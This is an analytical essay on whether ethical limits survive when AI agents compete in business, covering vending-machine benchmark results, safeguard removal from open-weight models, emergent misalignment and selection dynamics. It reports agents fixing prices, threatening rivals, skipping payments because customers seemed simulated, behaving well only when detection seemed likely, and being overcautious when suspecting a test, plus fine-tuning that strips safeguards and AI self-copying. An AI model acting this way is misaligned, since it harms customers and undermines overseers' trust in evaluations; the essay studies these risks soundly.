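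Comparisons of five or six runs can show that one model ends up with thousands of dollars more than another, but they are too small to show whether honesty consistently costs a model a few hundred dollars.

### What cartels were worth

The value of refusing to join a cartel is even harder to judge from the scores. A cartel raises prices for all its members, so it can make an agent richer without improving its rank. In one run, Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% under an agreement with its rivals. A cartel can also enrich an agent that stays out. When customers almost always choose the cheapest machine, an outsider can charge slightly less than the cartel and take most of the sales.

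This may be part of why GPT-5.5 did well in the Arena. In the five Arena runs that Andon Labs reported in June, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none, yet GPT-5.5 beat Fable 5. If GPT-5.5 was undercutting the other two, its refusal to collude earned it money, and g was negative.

That would depend on the others continuing to collude. If every agent refuses, prices fall to the competitive level and no outsider profits from anyone else's agreement. Cartel members can also punish an outsider, and Opus 4.8 often threatened to start a price war against agents that lowered their prices. The same act may also be more profitable in some groups than in others. In Andon Labs' other, internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, but these counts don't show how much the models gained by colluding.

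### Models that suspect a test

Many of the models recognized or suspected that the business was simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 once wondered whether anyone would report it for collusion, but went ahead because the simulation seemed to allow price-fixing. Another time it declined to collude because doing so was risky and probably against the rules.

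Andon Labs concluded that when Opus 4.8 behaved well, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instead reasoned that integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. In the keep-or-drop condition, Opus 4.8 was weighing the expected penalty, qF. A model that reasons this way has a weaker ethical limit than its record suggests, because it may drop that limit once it believes nobody is watching.

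Fable 5's behavior gave some support to that worry. In a single run, it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later considered a pricing agreement that it could pass off as market stabilization. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits depended on how easy an act was to detect, not how much harm it would do. The evidence is thin, but we would expect the same pattern from a firm that avoids misconduct only where it might get caught.

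Models can also become too cautious when they treat their situation as a test. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, 新智元 reported. It recalled the paper describing the benchmark, and treated a supplier's closure as a possible set-up and customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it bargained so weakly that it paid about 40% more for the same goods. The testers thought its risk aversion explained only part of the poor result. Someone who saw only the score and a clean record could easily attribute the effects of this caution to good conduct.

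These suspicions distort some measurements more than others. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may cheat more than it would in a real shop, while one that thinks examiners are grading its conduct may cheat less. The frequency of lies in Vending-Bench is therefore a poor guide to their frequency in business. The profit from a given lie is less affected, because it depends on the simulated supplier's response and not on the model's beliefs about the supplier. Real suppliers might respond differently, however, since they can ask to see a competitor's invoice or remember a fake one the next month.

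Tests with real businesses would settle some of this, and one has begun. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent their own businesses and compete to earn the most real money. At the start of December 2026, the fifteen businesses on display had made twelve sales in total. All fifteen were losing money, between $18 and $503 each, so there were no profits yet that honesty could have reduced.

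## How easily can ethical limits be removed from an AI system?

An ethical limit in an organization exists in many places. A bank's handbook may forbid staff to open accounts customers didn't request, but the limit also depends on tellers' habits, software checks and what new staff learn from older colleagues. An executive could delete the handbook rule in a minute, but changing the rest takes much more work. That work makes up most of K, the one-time cost of removal in the keep-or-drop condition.

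### How organizations lose their limits

The management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand argued in 2003 that corruption becomes normal in an organization through institutionalization, rationalization and socialization. The University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* illustrates the argument with a national pharmacy that defrauded Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people. Medicare wrongly denied about a tenth of the pharmacy's claims and did not correct its errors, so an official at the pharmacy told staff to enter every tenth claim twice instead of fighting the denials.

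Institutionalization turned that decision into a routine. Many employees shared the work, so the clerk who typed the duplicates didn't know what they were for, and the practice continued after the official left for another company. Rationalization made the fraud feel acceptable, since the official could reason that the pharmacy took only what Medicare owed it. This excuse only has to convince people in the group, though outsiders would probably reject it.

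Socialization passes the practice on to newcomers. Veterans set an example, praise those who join in and treat doubts as naive, and anyone who keeps objecting may be ostracized. Mergen, Özbilgin and Tekeste (2026), in *Normalization of toxicity in organizations*, note that groups also involve newcomers step by step until they are complicit. This takes effort, which has to be repeated as staff leave and are replaced. If newcomers never learned the practice, it would die out when the people who started it left.

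An organization can also lose a limit without anyone behaving corruptly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. NASA engineers had known for years about damage to the O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's boosters. They tried repairs and the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

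In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings had so little effect. After a flight with damage, the next often had less, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. They dismissed some incidents as too unusual to happen again, while others happened so often that the damage seemed to show the machine was working as predicted. Whatever NASA had accepted on one flight became the standard for the next. Stopping for a thorough analysis would have delayed launches, and NASA needed to stay on schedule to secure its yearly funding.

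NASA's safety standards slipped over years, so there were many chances to stop the decline. But the safety staff depended on the project teams for information and on NASA for their budget. NASA had similarly come to accept damage from falling foam before it lost the shuttle Columbia, seventeen years after Challenger.

Gradual erosion also makes K less of an obstacle than the condition suggests. An organization that loosens a limit slightly with each decision never bears the whole cost at once. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments in which getting away with small infractions made it easier for people to justify larger ones.

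The slide is also slow to reverse. After the Challenger disaster, NASA created a new safety office but did not give it the authority the investigating commission had called for, and some of the reforms it did carry out lapsed over the following years. Mergen and colleagues likewise describe harmful workplace cultures that persisted despite new leaders, regulators and sincere attempts at reform.

### Who can change a model

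A model's weights hold whatever limits it learned in training, so anyone who can change the weights can change those limits without having to persuade a workforce. How many people can do this depends on how the developer makes the model available.

People can use a closed model only through its developer's interface, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains. The developer can see who is using the model, run separate filters on its inputs and outputs, and update, restrict or withdraw it. Customers write instructions for the model, and some developers let them fine-tune it, but the developer keeps the weights. By contrast, nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has released it.

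The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Removing these models' safeguards also takes little work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make safeguards hard to remove and found that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo them. Each step is one small update of the weights, so this is a tiny fraction of the work of building the model.

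People do remove these limits in practice. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center reports that, in a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse, open-weight models that someone had altered to remove their safeguards had almost none left. Such models aren't necessarily weak, since an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

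### Limits that nobody meant to remove

Training a model for some other purpose can weaken its ethical limits by accident. The keep-or-drop condition doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that somebody weighs the drawbacks and decides whether to keep the limits.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this happens when models train to win customers. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pairs of sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty buyers with different personalities, who each commented on the two pitches and picked one. The sales model then trained on the pitch that most buyers preferred. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the buyers' comments.

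El and Zou repeated the experiment with campaign statements based on candidates' biographies and social media posts based on news articles. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The models had instructions to be truthful, but in one example a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail the product description did not mention.

The table shows the paper's headline results, with the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

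| Setting | Gain with the audience | What increased | Relative rise | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing | 14.0% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Disinformation | 22.3% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Populist rhetoric | 12.5% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Disinformation | 188.6% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 16.3% | 1.60% → 1.86% |

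The sales result is much weaker than it sounds. Simulated buyers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, and the 6.3% is the margin above the 50% expected from equally good pitches, not growth in sales. Deception rose by about three pitches in a thousand, under a different version of the training from the one that produced the 6.3%. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged the same share, 2.54%, of each model's pitches.

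The elections row has a similar problem, since the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rises in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. The social media figures all come from Qwen with the same training, and its disinformation nearly tripled. But Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9% under that training, even though its posts also became more popular.

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. When El and Zou used a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of personality, deceptive marketing and populism rose again on average. Election disinformation didn't rise, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The commercial gain seems more robust, because human participants also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

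Training for popularity can make a model less honest, but how much depends on the model and the audience. A company that tracked only its sales would hardly notice three extra misleading pitches per thousand. El and Zou trained each model for only one pass over the data, so we don't know whether the effects of many rounds would add up, as the effects of NASA's decisions did.

Another kind of accident affects conduct much more broadly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

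The effect largely disappears if the same bad code appears in the training data as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), so it isn't simply a result of learning to write bad code. One explanation is that a model learns what sort of character would write such code and then plays that character elsewhere, though researchers still disagree about this.

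Domingues and colleagues measured the effect in eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned separately on thirteen datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. If a model deceived in 50% of its answers before training, a shift of 0.425 would bring it to about 71%.

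The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may explain part of its score. Fine-tuning on the same questions with good answers had almost no effect, so the bad answers must have caused most of the change.

The two newest models had the smallest shifts, but this may not mean that developers are solving the problem. The fine-tuning method reached less of Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual architecture, than of the other models, and this could explain its small shift. Gemma-4-31B, the other new model, had an average shift of only 0.079 but a shift of 0.425 in deception. Deception rose in all eight models, though negligibly in Qwen3.8-27B. These results come from one training run per model on each dataset, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

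Developers can sometimes prevent fine-tuning from causing broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a particular pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules but found none that improved conduct elsewhere while teaching the narrow task equally well. Domingues and colleagues conclude from earlier work that the available remedies reduce the effect without removing it, and that some only hide it until a certain context triggers it.

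A company that fine-tunes a model may lose an ethical limit at no cost, but it needs extra tests and perhaps extra training to keep that limit. The usual tests can also miss the damage. Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that most researchers ask, but they had become noticeably more discriminatory.

### Limits that survive further training

Developers can make some limits harder to remove by changing what a model learns. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology that could help someone build a weapon, using harmless related knowledge as a stand-in. They filtered such text out of the pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which a model first learns, and trained several models from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation and did not noticeably weaken the models' other abilities.

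The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material, making filtering more than ten times as durable as earlier methods. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is still not very much, and that good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. A similar cost would deter most individuals, but not a government or a large company.

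Later work casts doubt on even this result. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that a change that required few resources could erase the filtered model's advantage. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes a general difficulty. A developer must choose a defence before releasing the weights, while whoever alters the model can decide afterwards how long to train it.

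Filtering training data works for removing knowledge, but most ethical limits are dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text did not reliably stop a model from becoming toxic or complying with harmful requests. They suspect that a model can learn such behaviour without precise facts. The same seems likely for dishonesty, since a vending-machine agent only needs to know what it pays for a soda to lie about the price. Even when filtering removes knowledge about weapons, it doesn't make the model unwilling to help, and the filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it.

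It is hard to know how durable the limits of the strongest open-weight models are, because few developers publish tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported trying to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning before release. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), some newer approaches look promising, but nobody has yet demonstrated them on models of that size.

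### Putting a limit back

If changing the weights can remove a limit quickly, it might also restore one quickly. The simplest way is to go back to an earlier copy. A developer that keeps the old weights can replace a faulty closed model for all its customers, whereas NASA could not go back to an earlier copy of its culture. But the developer first has to notice the fault and want the old limit back.

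Ethical limits may be easier to remove from a model than to restore. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran, to push it towards honesty. It became more honest than the original model on a separate test, but between 20.8% and 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. This was one experiment with one kind of repair, so it can't settle the question.

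If a model's weights are open, anyone who wants to restore its ethical limits can download the original version again, but the developer can't replace the altered copies that other people hold.

### Who can remove a limit for almost nothing?

Removing an ethical limit from a closed model takes its developer little technical work. Developers retrain their models all the time, and in Vending-Bench, deception disappeared with one Claude model and returned two weeks later in another. To remove a limit on purpose, a developer also has to get its managers and staff to accept the decision and rewrite its policies and contracts, much as any other firm would. This can be expensive, although companies do rewrite their own safety policies.

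A deployer that rents a closed model usually can't remove the model's limits, but it can write different instructions or, where the developer allows it, fine-tune the model. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's job on election content, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or engagement. If neither method works, the deployer has to switch to another model, so its K is the cost of switching. That cost may be low for a company whose software works with several suppliers, but it was apparently high for the American military, which kept using Claude during its dispute with Anthropic.

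K is very close to zero for people and companies that hold an open-weight model's weights and want to change its dispositions, for instance to make it lie to suppliers or stop refusing requests. They need nobody's permission and have no workforce to retrain, so only the running penalties in the condition can make them keep the limit. K may be higher where a developer has filtered out dangerous knowledge, because the holder has to find that knowledge and teach it to the model.

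## What changes when the competitors can be copied?

Ethical limits can become rare even if nobody removes them. For example, if firms that pay bribes grow faster than firms that refuse, the bribe-payers will handle a growing share of business. This is selection, the spread of a trait because its holders grow faster or others copy them more. Selection among firms has been weak, which may partly explain why principled firms still exist. AI models could face much stronger selection, because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy it exactly.

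### Why the best firms don't take over

The writer Gwern Branwen asked why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) quotes Branwen's answer that corporations consist of people, and nobody can copy people. A corporation may not even be able to reproduce itself from one decade to the next.

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to genes in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as checking an invoice. Much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, meaning the people who use it can't fully explain it. A firm therefore has trouble reproducing even its own routines when it opens a second plant, and a rival that sees them only from outside has more trouble still.

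Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson later used a similar difficulty to explain why firms that look alike can perform very differently for years. Many good management practices depend on informal understandings between managers and staff. Suppose a factory lets any worker who sees a defect stop the production line. A rival can copy that rule in a day, but its workers won't use it until they believe their managers won't hold the lost output against them. Ethical limits and some kinds of misconduct probably spread between firms just as slowly.

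Selection does act on firms in one way, since incompetent ones go bankrupt. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, compares this to how stars that burn out quickly are less likely to be visible tonight, even though long-lived stars don't pass their longevity on to new ones. Bankruptcy likewise removes a bad firm without making the next one better. Firms sometimes spin off new companies, but much of a firm's character comes from a few senior people, who can't run both companies. Yudkowsky concludes that the complex features of firms come mainly from human design, and that selection has added very little.

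### The Price equation

The Price equation makes this argument precise. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is how much of the trait a member of the population has, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average. A member's fitness, w, is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection, and is positive if members with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term measures how much the trait changes when members are copied. Δz is the difference in the trait between a member and its successors, and E averages that difference across the population, giving more weight to members with more successors.

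Suppose half of all firms pay bribes, so z is 1 for them and 0 for the rest. A firm that refuses leaves one successor, and a firm that bribes leaves 1.05. A successor can be a spin-off, an imitator or the firm itself, and the extra 0.05 can be growth. Average fitness is then 1.025 and the covariance is 0.0125. If copying is perfect, the last term is zero and the share of bribing firms rises by 0.0125/1.025, from 50% to about 51.2%.

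Now suppose that 2.4% of the bribing firms' successors turn honest, perhaps because a new manager disapproves or never learned whom to pay. The last term becomes about −0.0125, which cancels the covariance, so bribery stops spreading.

Fitness here is relative to other members of the population, so a trait that benefits everyone equally doesn't spread. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that saves a whole species from extinction. The gene becomes no more common, because those without it survive too. Similarly, if a bank's honesty improves the public's opinion of all banks equally, that improvement gives the bank no advantage over its competitors.

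The covariance is also zero if every member is the same. A million identical copies of one model can't evolve, however fast they multiply, because selection needs differences to act on. It can only act between different models, or between versions that somebody has altered.

### How long selection takes

A small advantage needs many generations to matter. Suppose that a variant starts at 1% of a population and has a 5% advantage per generation. Each generation multiplies its odds by 1.05, and the odds have to rise from 1:99 to 1:1, so the number of generations is

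n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

That takes 94 years if a generation lasts a year, but less than eight years if it lasts a month.

The variant takes longer to spread when copying is imperfect. The table assumes that a fraction of the variant's copies lose the advantageous trait in each generation, and that no other member of the population gains it.

| Copies that lose the trait | Generations from 1% to 50% | Time with monthly generations | Eventual share |
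|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94 | 7.8 years | 100% |
| 1% | 127 | 10.5 years | 79% |
| 2% | 206 | 17.1 years | 58% |
| 3% | Never reaches 50% | – | 37% |
| 5% | Never reaches 50% | – | 0% |

A loss rate of about 4.8% cancels a 5% advantage. Nobody has measured this rate for the ethics of firms, but a company that replaces a tenth of its staff every year and its chief executive every few years could easily exceed 4.8%. DNA, by contrast, makes about one error per hundred million units copied, according to Yudkowsky, and a gene with a 3% advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations. Yudkowsky thought corporations had been through ten generations at most. Copying a file of weights is almost error-free, so AI models belong in the first row of the table unless somebody changes them on purpose.

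The example leaves out luck. In biology, a single new mutant usually dies out before it can spread, even if it has an advantage. Its chance of taking over is about twice that advantage, or roughly 10% here. A developer that likes a new model can avoid this risk by running a million copies on the first day.

The 5% figure is invented, and it could apply to either side. If buyers preferred models with a certain ethical limit, the same arithmetic would describe how quickly that limit spread. Exact copying and short generations make selection faster, but they don't determine which traits it favours.

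### Firms made of copies

In an essay, Patel, who hosts a podcast about technology, imagines a company in which AI does all the work, including the management. Such a company could copy its best engineer a thousand times, copy a whole team whose members work well together, or use its best division as the template for a new company. Patel considers this the most profound difference from human firms, since a firm that could reproduce its culture exactly would meet the condition that Yudkowsky found missing. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

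If a company could copy its departments, it would copy their ethical limits too. An honest purchasing department could spread through an economy as easily as a crooked one, and the more profitable of the two would probably spread further.

Competitors couldn't make exact copies of each other's models, though, unless the weights were open. Patel expects intellectual property to become more valuable once labour is easy to copy. General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, but it can't get Tesla's self-driving model without stealing it. A rival can study what a closed model does and train its own to do something similar, which is closer to how firms have always copied each other.

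### Does selection favour AI with fewer limits?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that natural selection applies to AI. It starts with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects AI to meet all three because many different models will exist, developers will build new ones from old ones, and customers will adopt some more than others.

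Hendrycks argues that an agent that merely avoids getting caught has all the options of one that never breaks the law, and more, so it does at least as well in ordinary situations and better when breaking the law is advantageous. Companies that want to beat their rivals will therefore adopt agents with weaker limits. AI generations could also be very short, lasting minutes rather than decades if AI systems came to design their successors, so a slight advantage would soon add up. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread themselves at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

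The claim about options assumes that an agent judges its chances well and that others treat both agents alike. An agent that overestimates its chances of getting away with a crime may do worse than one that never considers committing it. Others may also prefer to deal with an agent that can't cheat them. Ao and Wu (2026) model this possibility in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*.

The comparison also holds everything else equal, but selection acts on whole models. A company that picks a model because it codes well also gets that model's ethical limits. This resembles what biologists call hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. The Vending-Bench results are consistent with this, since business skill seemed to matter far more than lying. An ethical limit that puts a model at a slight disadvantage can therefore become very common if the most capable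 model happens to have it.

Hitchhiking protects a limit only while people can't separate the limit from the rest of the model. Someone can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove the limit and keep the skill. The original and the altered version then compete, differing only in the limit, which is the situation Hendrycks describes.

### Who decides which models spread

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection within days, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He argued that AI will evolve to please people, at least for a while, because people decide which systems to use and recommend, and few want to hire a ruthless assistant. People can also set terms for an AI, as they do for employees, and stop investing in one that shirks. Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered only a verbal argument and asked for a formal model that included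 these choices.

Boudry and Friederich make the same point in *The Selfish Machine?* by comparing AI development to dog breeding. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people have long refused to breed from dogs that bite. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but the results of domestication depend on what the breeders want. They argue that AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. They add that AI development is only marginally Darwinian, since developers borrow ideas from each other and make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small accidental ones.

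This seems right about present AI, and it makes Hendrycks's conclusion much less certain. But it doesn't imply that ethical limits are safe. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that some people breed fighting dogs, and that an army could breed AI for lethality. Buyers who mean no harm may also choose the model that wins them the most customers, and in El and Zou's experiment that model tended to be slightly more deceptive.

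Whether buyers select for a limit depends on who benefits from it. Boudry and Friederich use aviation as an example of a technology that became safer under competition. Airlines had a strong reason to care about safety, because their passengers didn't want to die in a crash. Deployers have a similar reason to want a limit that protects their own money. A limit that protects strangers is more like safety at a nuclear power station, where the neighbours bear much of the risk and the customers just want electricity. Nuclear power also became safer, but through regulation rather than customer choice.

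Laws could do the same for AI by making certain models illegal to sell or expensive to use. In the keep-or-drop condition, this raises qF, and a high enough penalty reverses the direction of selection. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate than reactors were. Reactors fail in a few well-understood ways, such as loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI can do harm in too many ways to list in advance.

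### Breeders judge by appearances

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who research evolution and AI, are less reassured by human control over copying. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, their paper distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection comes from an open environment. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that things can go wrong even in the breeder scenario. As AI systems grow more complex, they argue, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and a limited number of tests can't rule out rare and catastrophic failures.

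Another problem is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may make it harder to control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the work took place. Farmers didn't have this problem when they bred cows for milk, because producing more milk didn't make cows harder to control.

Boudry and Friederich object that it is circular to suppose an AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders, because it would need to be selfish already in order to hide it. That is a fair objection to claims about deliberate deception, but selection can favor hidden misconduct even when no model intends to deceive. If buyers punish only the misconduct they can see, they will keep choosing models whose misconduct is hard to see. Fable 5, whose limits seemed to depend on how easy an act was to detect, would do well with such buyers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of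 Humans and AI* (2026) models selection when people penalize self-directed AI, and notes that an AI can avoid the penalty by merely appearing aligned or by reproducing through channels that people don't control.

If AI systems copied themselves without human control, buyers' preferences would stop mattering, and selection would favour whatever kept the copies running. Boudry and Friederich agree that this would be dangerous, and they compare it to domestic animals going feral. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. Müller and colleagues don't yet consider this evolution, which would also require the copies to differ in ways that they passed on and to go through many generations.

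### Exact copies keep good limits too

A company that grows from a hundred employees to ten thousand has to teach its ethics to thousands of people who never met its founders. Some will learn them badly, and others will bring habits from their previous jobs. A developer that runs ten thousand copies of a model doesn't have this problem, because every copy has the same limits.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. An emulation's owner could save it, test the motives of its copies exhaustively in staged situations, and then run as many copies as the work required. Experience might change a copy's values, so each would work only briefly before a fresh copy of the saved version replaced it. Shulman thought that emulations willing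 to accept this treatment would be far more productive than self-interested ones and would dominate an unregulated market. Two states that distrusted each other could also use joint teams of such copies to enforce a treaty, because each state would know its own inspectors' motives.

In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general. Language models already resemble the saved state in one respect, because a new conversation normally starts from the same weights as the last. An agent that keeps notes over months of work can still drift, but its operator can delete the notes.

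The economist Robin Hanson doubted that shared values would be so easy to maintain. His Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* points out that copies assigned to different jobs adapt to them, and that nobody may be able to merge what they have learned back into a single mind. A firm that always returns to one saved version gives up that learning, and the version that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Deployers today that fine-tune a separate model for each task also gain skill, but each round of training may accidentally weaken a limit on the model's behavior, as the experiments on insecure code showed.

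Copying preserves a limit only as long as the owner keeps copying the same version. Shulman also saw a danger that competition between groups of copies would lead owners to change versions. If falling slightly behind meant losing everything, they would adopt changes that raised productivity even at some risk of altering the copies' values.

### One flaw in every copy

Copies of one model may all fall for the same trick, whereas human staff have different weaknesses. Suppose a fraudster's trick works on 1% of people and a bank has a thousand clerks. If the fraudster tries it on all of them, about ten will fall for it, and some of the others will probably raise the alarm. Now suppose the bank uses a thousand copies of one model instead, and the trick has a 1% chance of working on that model. If it works, it may work on all thousand copies. The expected number of successes is ten in both cases,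 but a bank can absorb ten losses fairly easily, while a thousand at once might ruin it.

Real copies don't always fail together, because they see different messages and usually generate text partly at random. Claude Opus 5 earned different amounts in different runs of Vending-Bench, although every run used the same weights. The risk for a bank with a thousand copies therefore lies somewhere between the two cases. But the example leaves out that a fraudster with access to one copy can rehearse on it until the trick works.

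Wide use also turns rare flaws into frequent events. If a model breaks a limit once in 100,000 tasks, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. Copies that together perform ten million tasks a day will break the limit about a hundred times a day. But the developer of a closed model can replace every copy once it finds the flaw.

Deployers could protect themselves from a shared flaw by using several different models, much as farmers plant different seeds so that one disease can't destroy the whole field, an example Hendrycks gives. But the Price equation implies that selection acts on variety, so a mixed population of models is more likely, over time, to lose a limit that makes models less competitive.

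### Is the survival of principled firms evidence about AI?

Suppose half the firms in a market keep an ethical limit, and those without it have a 5% advantage per generation. After ten generations, even with perfect copying, the principled firms would still make up 38% of the market. An observer would find plenty of them, many doing well, and could easily conclude that the limit had not hurt them. If each generation lasts a month, ten years is 120 generations, and the same 5% advantage would reduce the principled firms' share to 0.3%.

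The survival of principled firms is, by itself, very weak evidence that AI models with ethical limits would survive. Firms haven't competed for long enough, or copied each other accurately enough, for selection to remove the principled ones, so we would expect to see them whether their limits were free or moderately expensive. Their survival is somewhat better evidence about developers, which are also firms that can't be cloned. But a developer can survive with its principles intact while customers move to other models.

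Whether a firm's survival holds lessons for AI can depend on why it survived. If its ethical limits lasted because customers or courts took away the gains from misconduct, rivals without those limits had no advantage, and faster copying would not have given them one. An AI model in the same position would be safe from selection for the same reason, provided that customers and courts could see what it did. If the limits lasted only because dishonest competitors were slow to expand and hard to imitate, that protection largely disappears when a competitor is a file that can be copied quickly.

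## Who refuses improper instructions when AI does the work?

A manager who wants something improper done usually needs other people to do it, and some of them may refuse, resign or tell an outsider. In the keep-or-drop condition, h is what refusals and departures cost the firm. Staff who report misconduct also raise q, the chance of a legal penalty. Replacing those people with AI agents could therefore lower both h and q.

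### What staff cost a firm that misbehaves

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds that came to light in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, in 7%.

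Employees come across fraud in the course of their work, so they can find it with little extra effort, but reporting it can badly damage their careers. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their duties. Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under an American law on fraud against the government, whistleblowers can collect 15–30% of the money recovered. Such cases are more likely in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection for whistleblowers introduced after the Enron scandal had any effect.

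The 17% figure doesn't show how often employees who know about a fraud speak up. Dozens of people may have known about each fraud, and it took only one of them to expose it. Frauds that everyone kept quiet about may not be in the sample.

Staff can also make misconduct expensive by asking for more pay. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited people for short online jobs, told some of them about the employer's social responsibility, and recorded the pay they would accept. On Elance, a marketplace for skilled freelancers, workers who were told this bid 44% less for the same job. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where most tasks take a few minutes, the average effect was marginal, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded.

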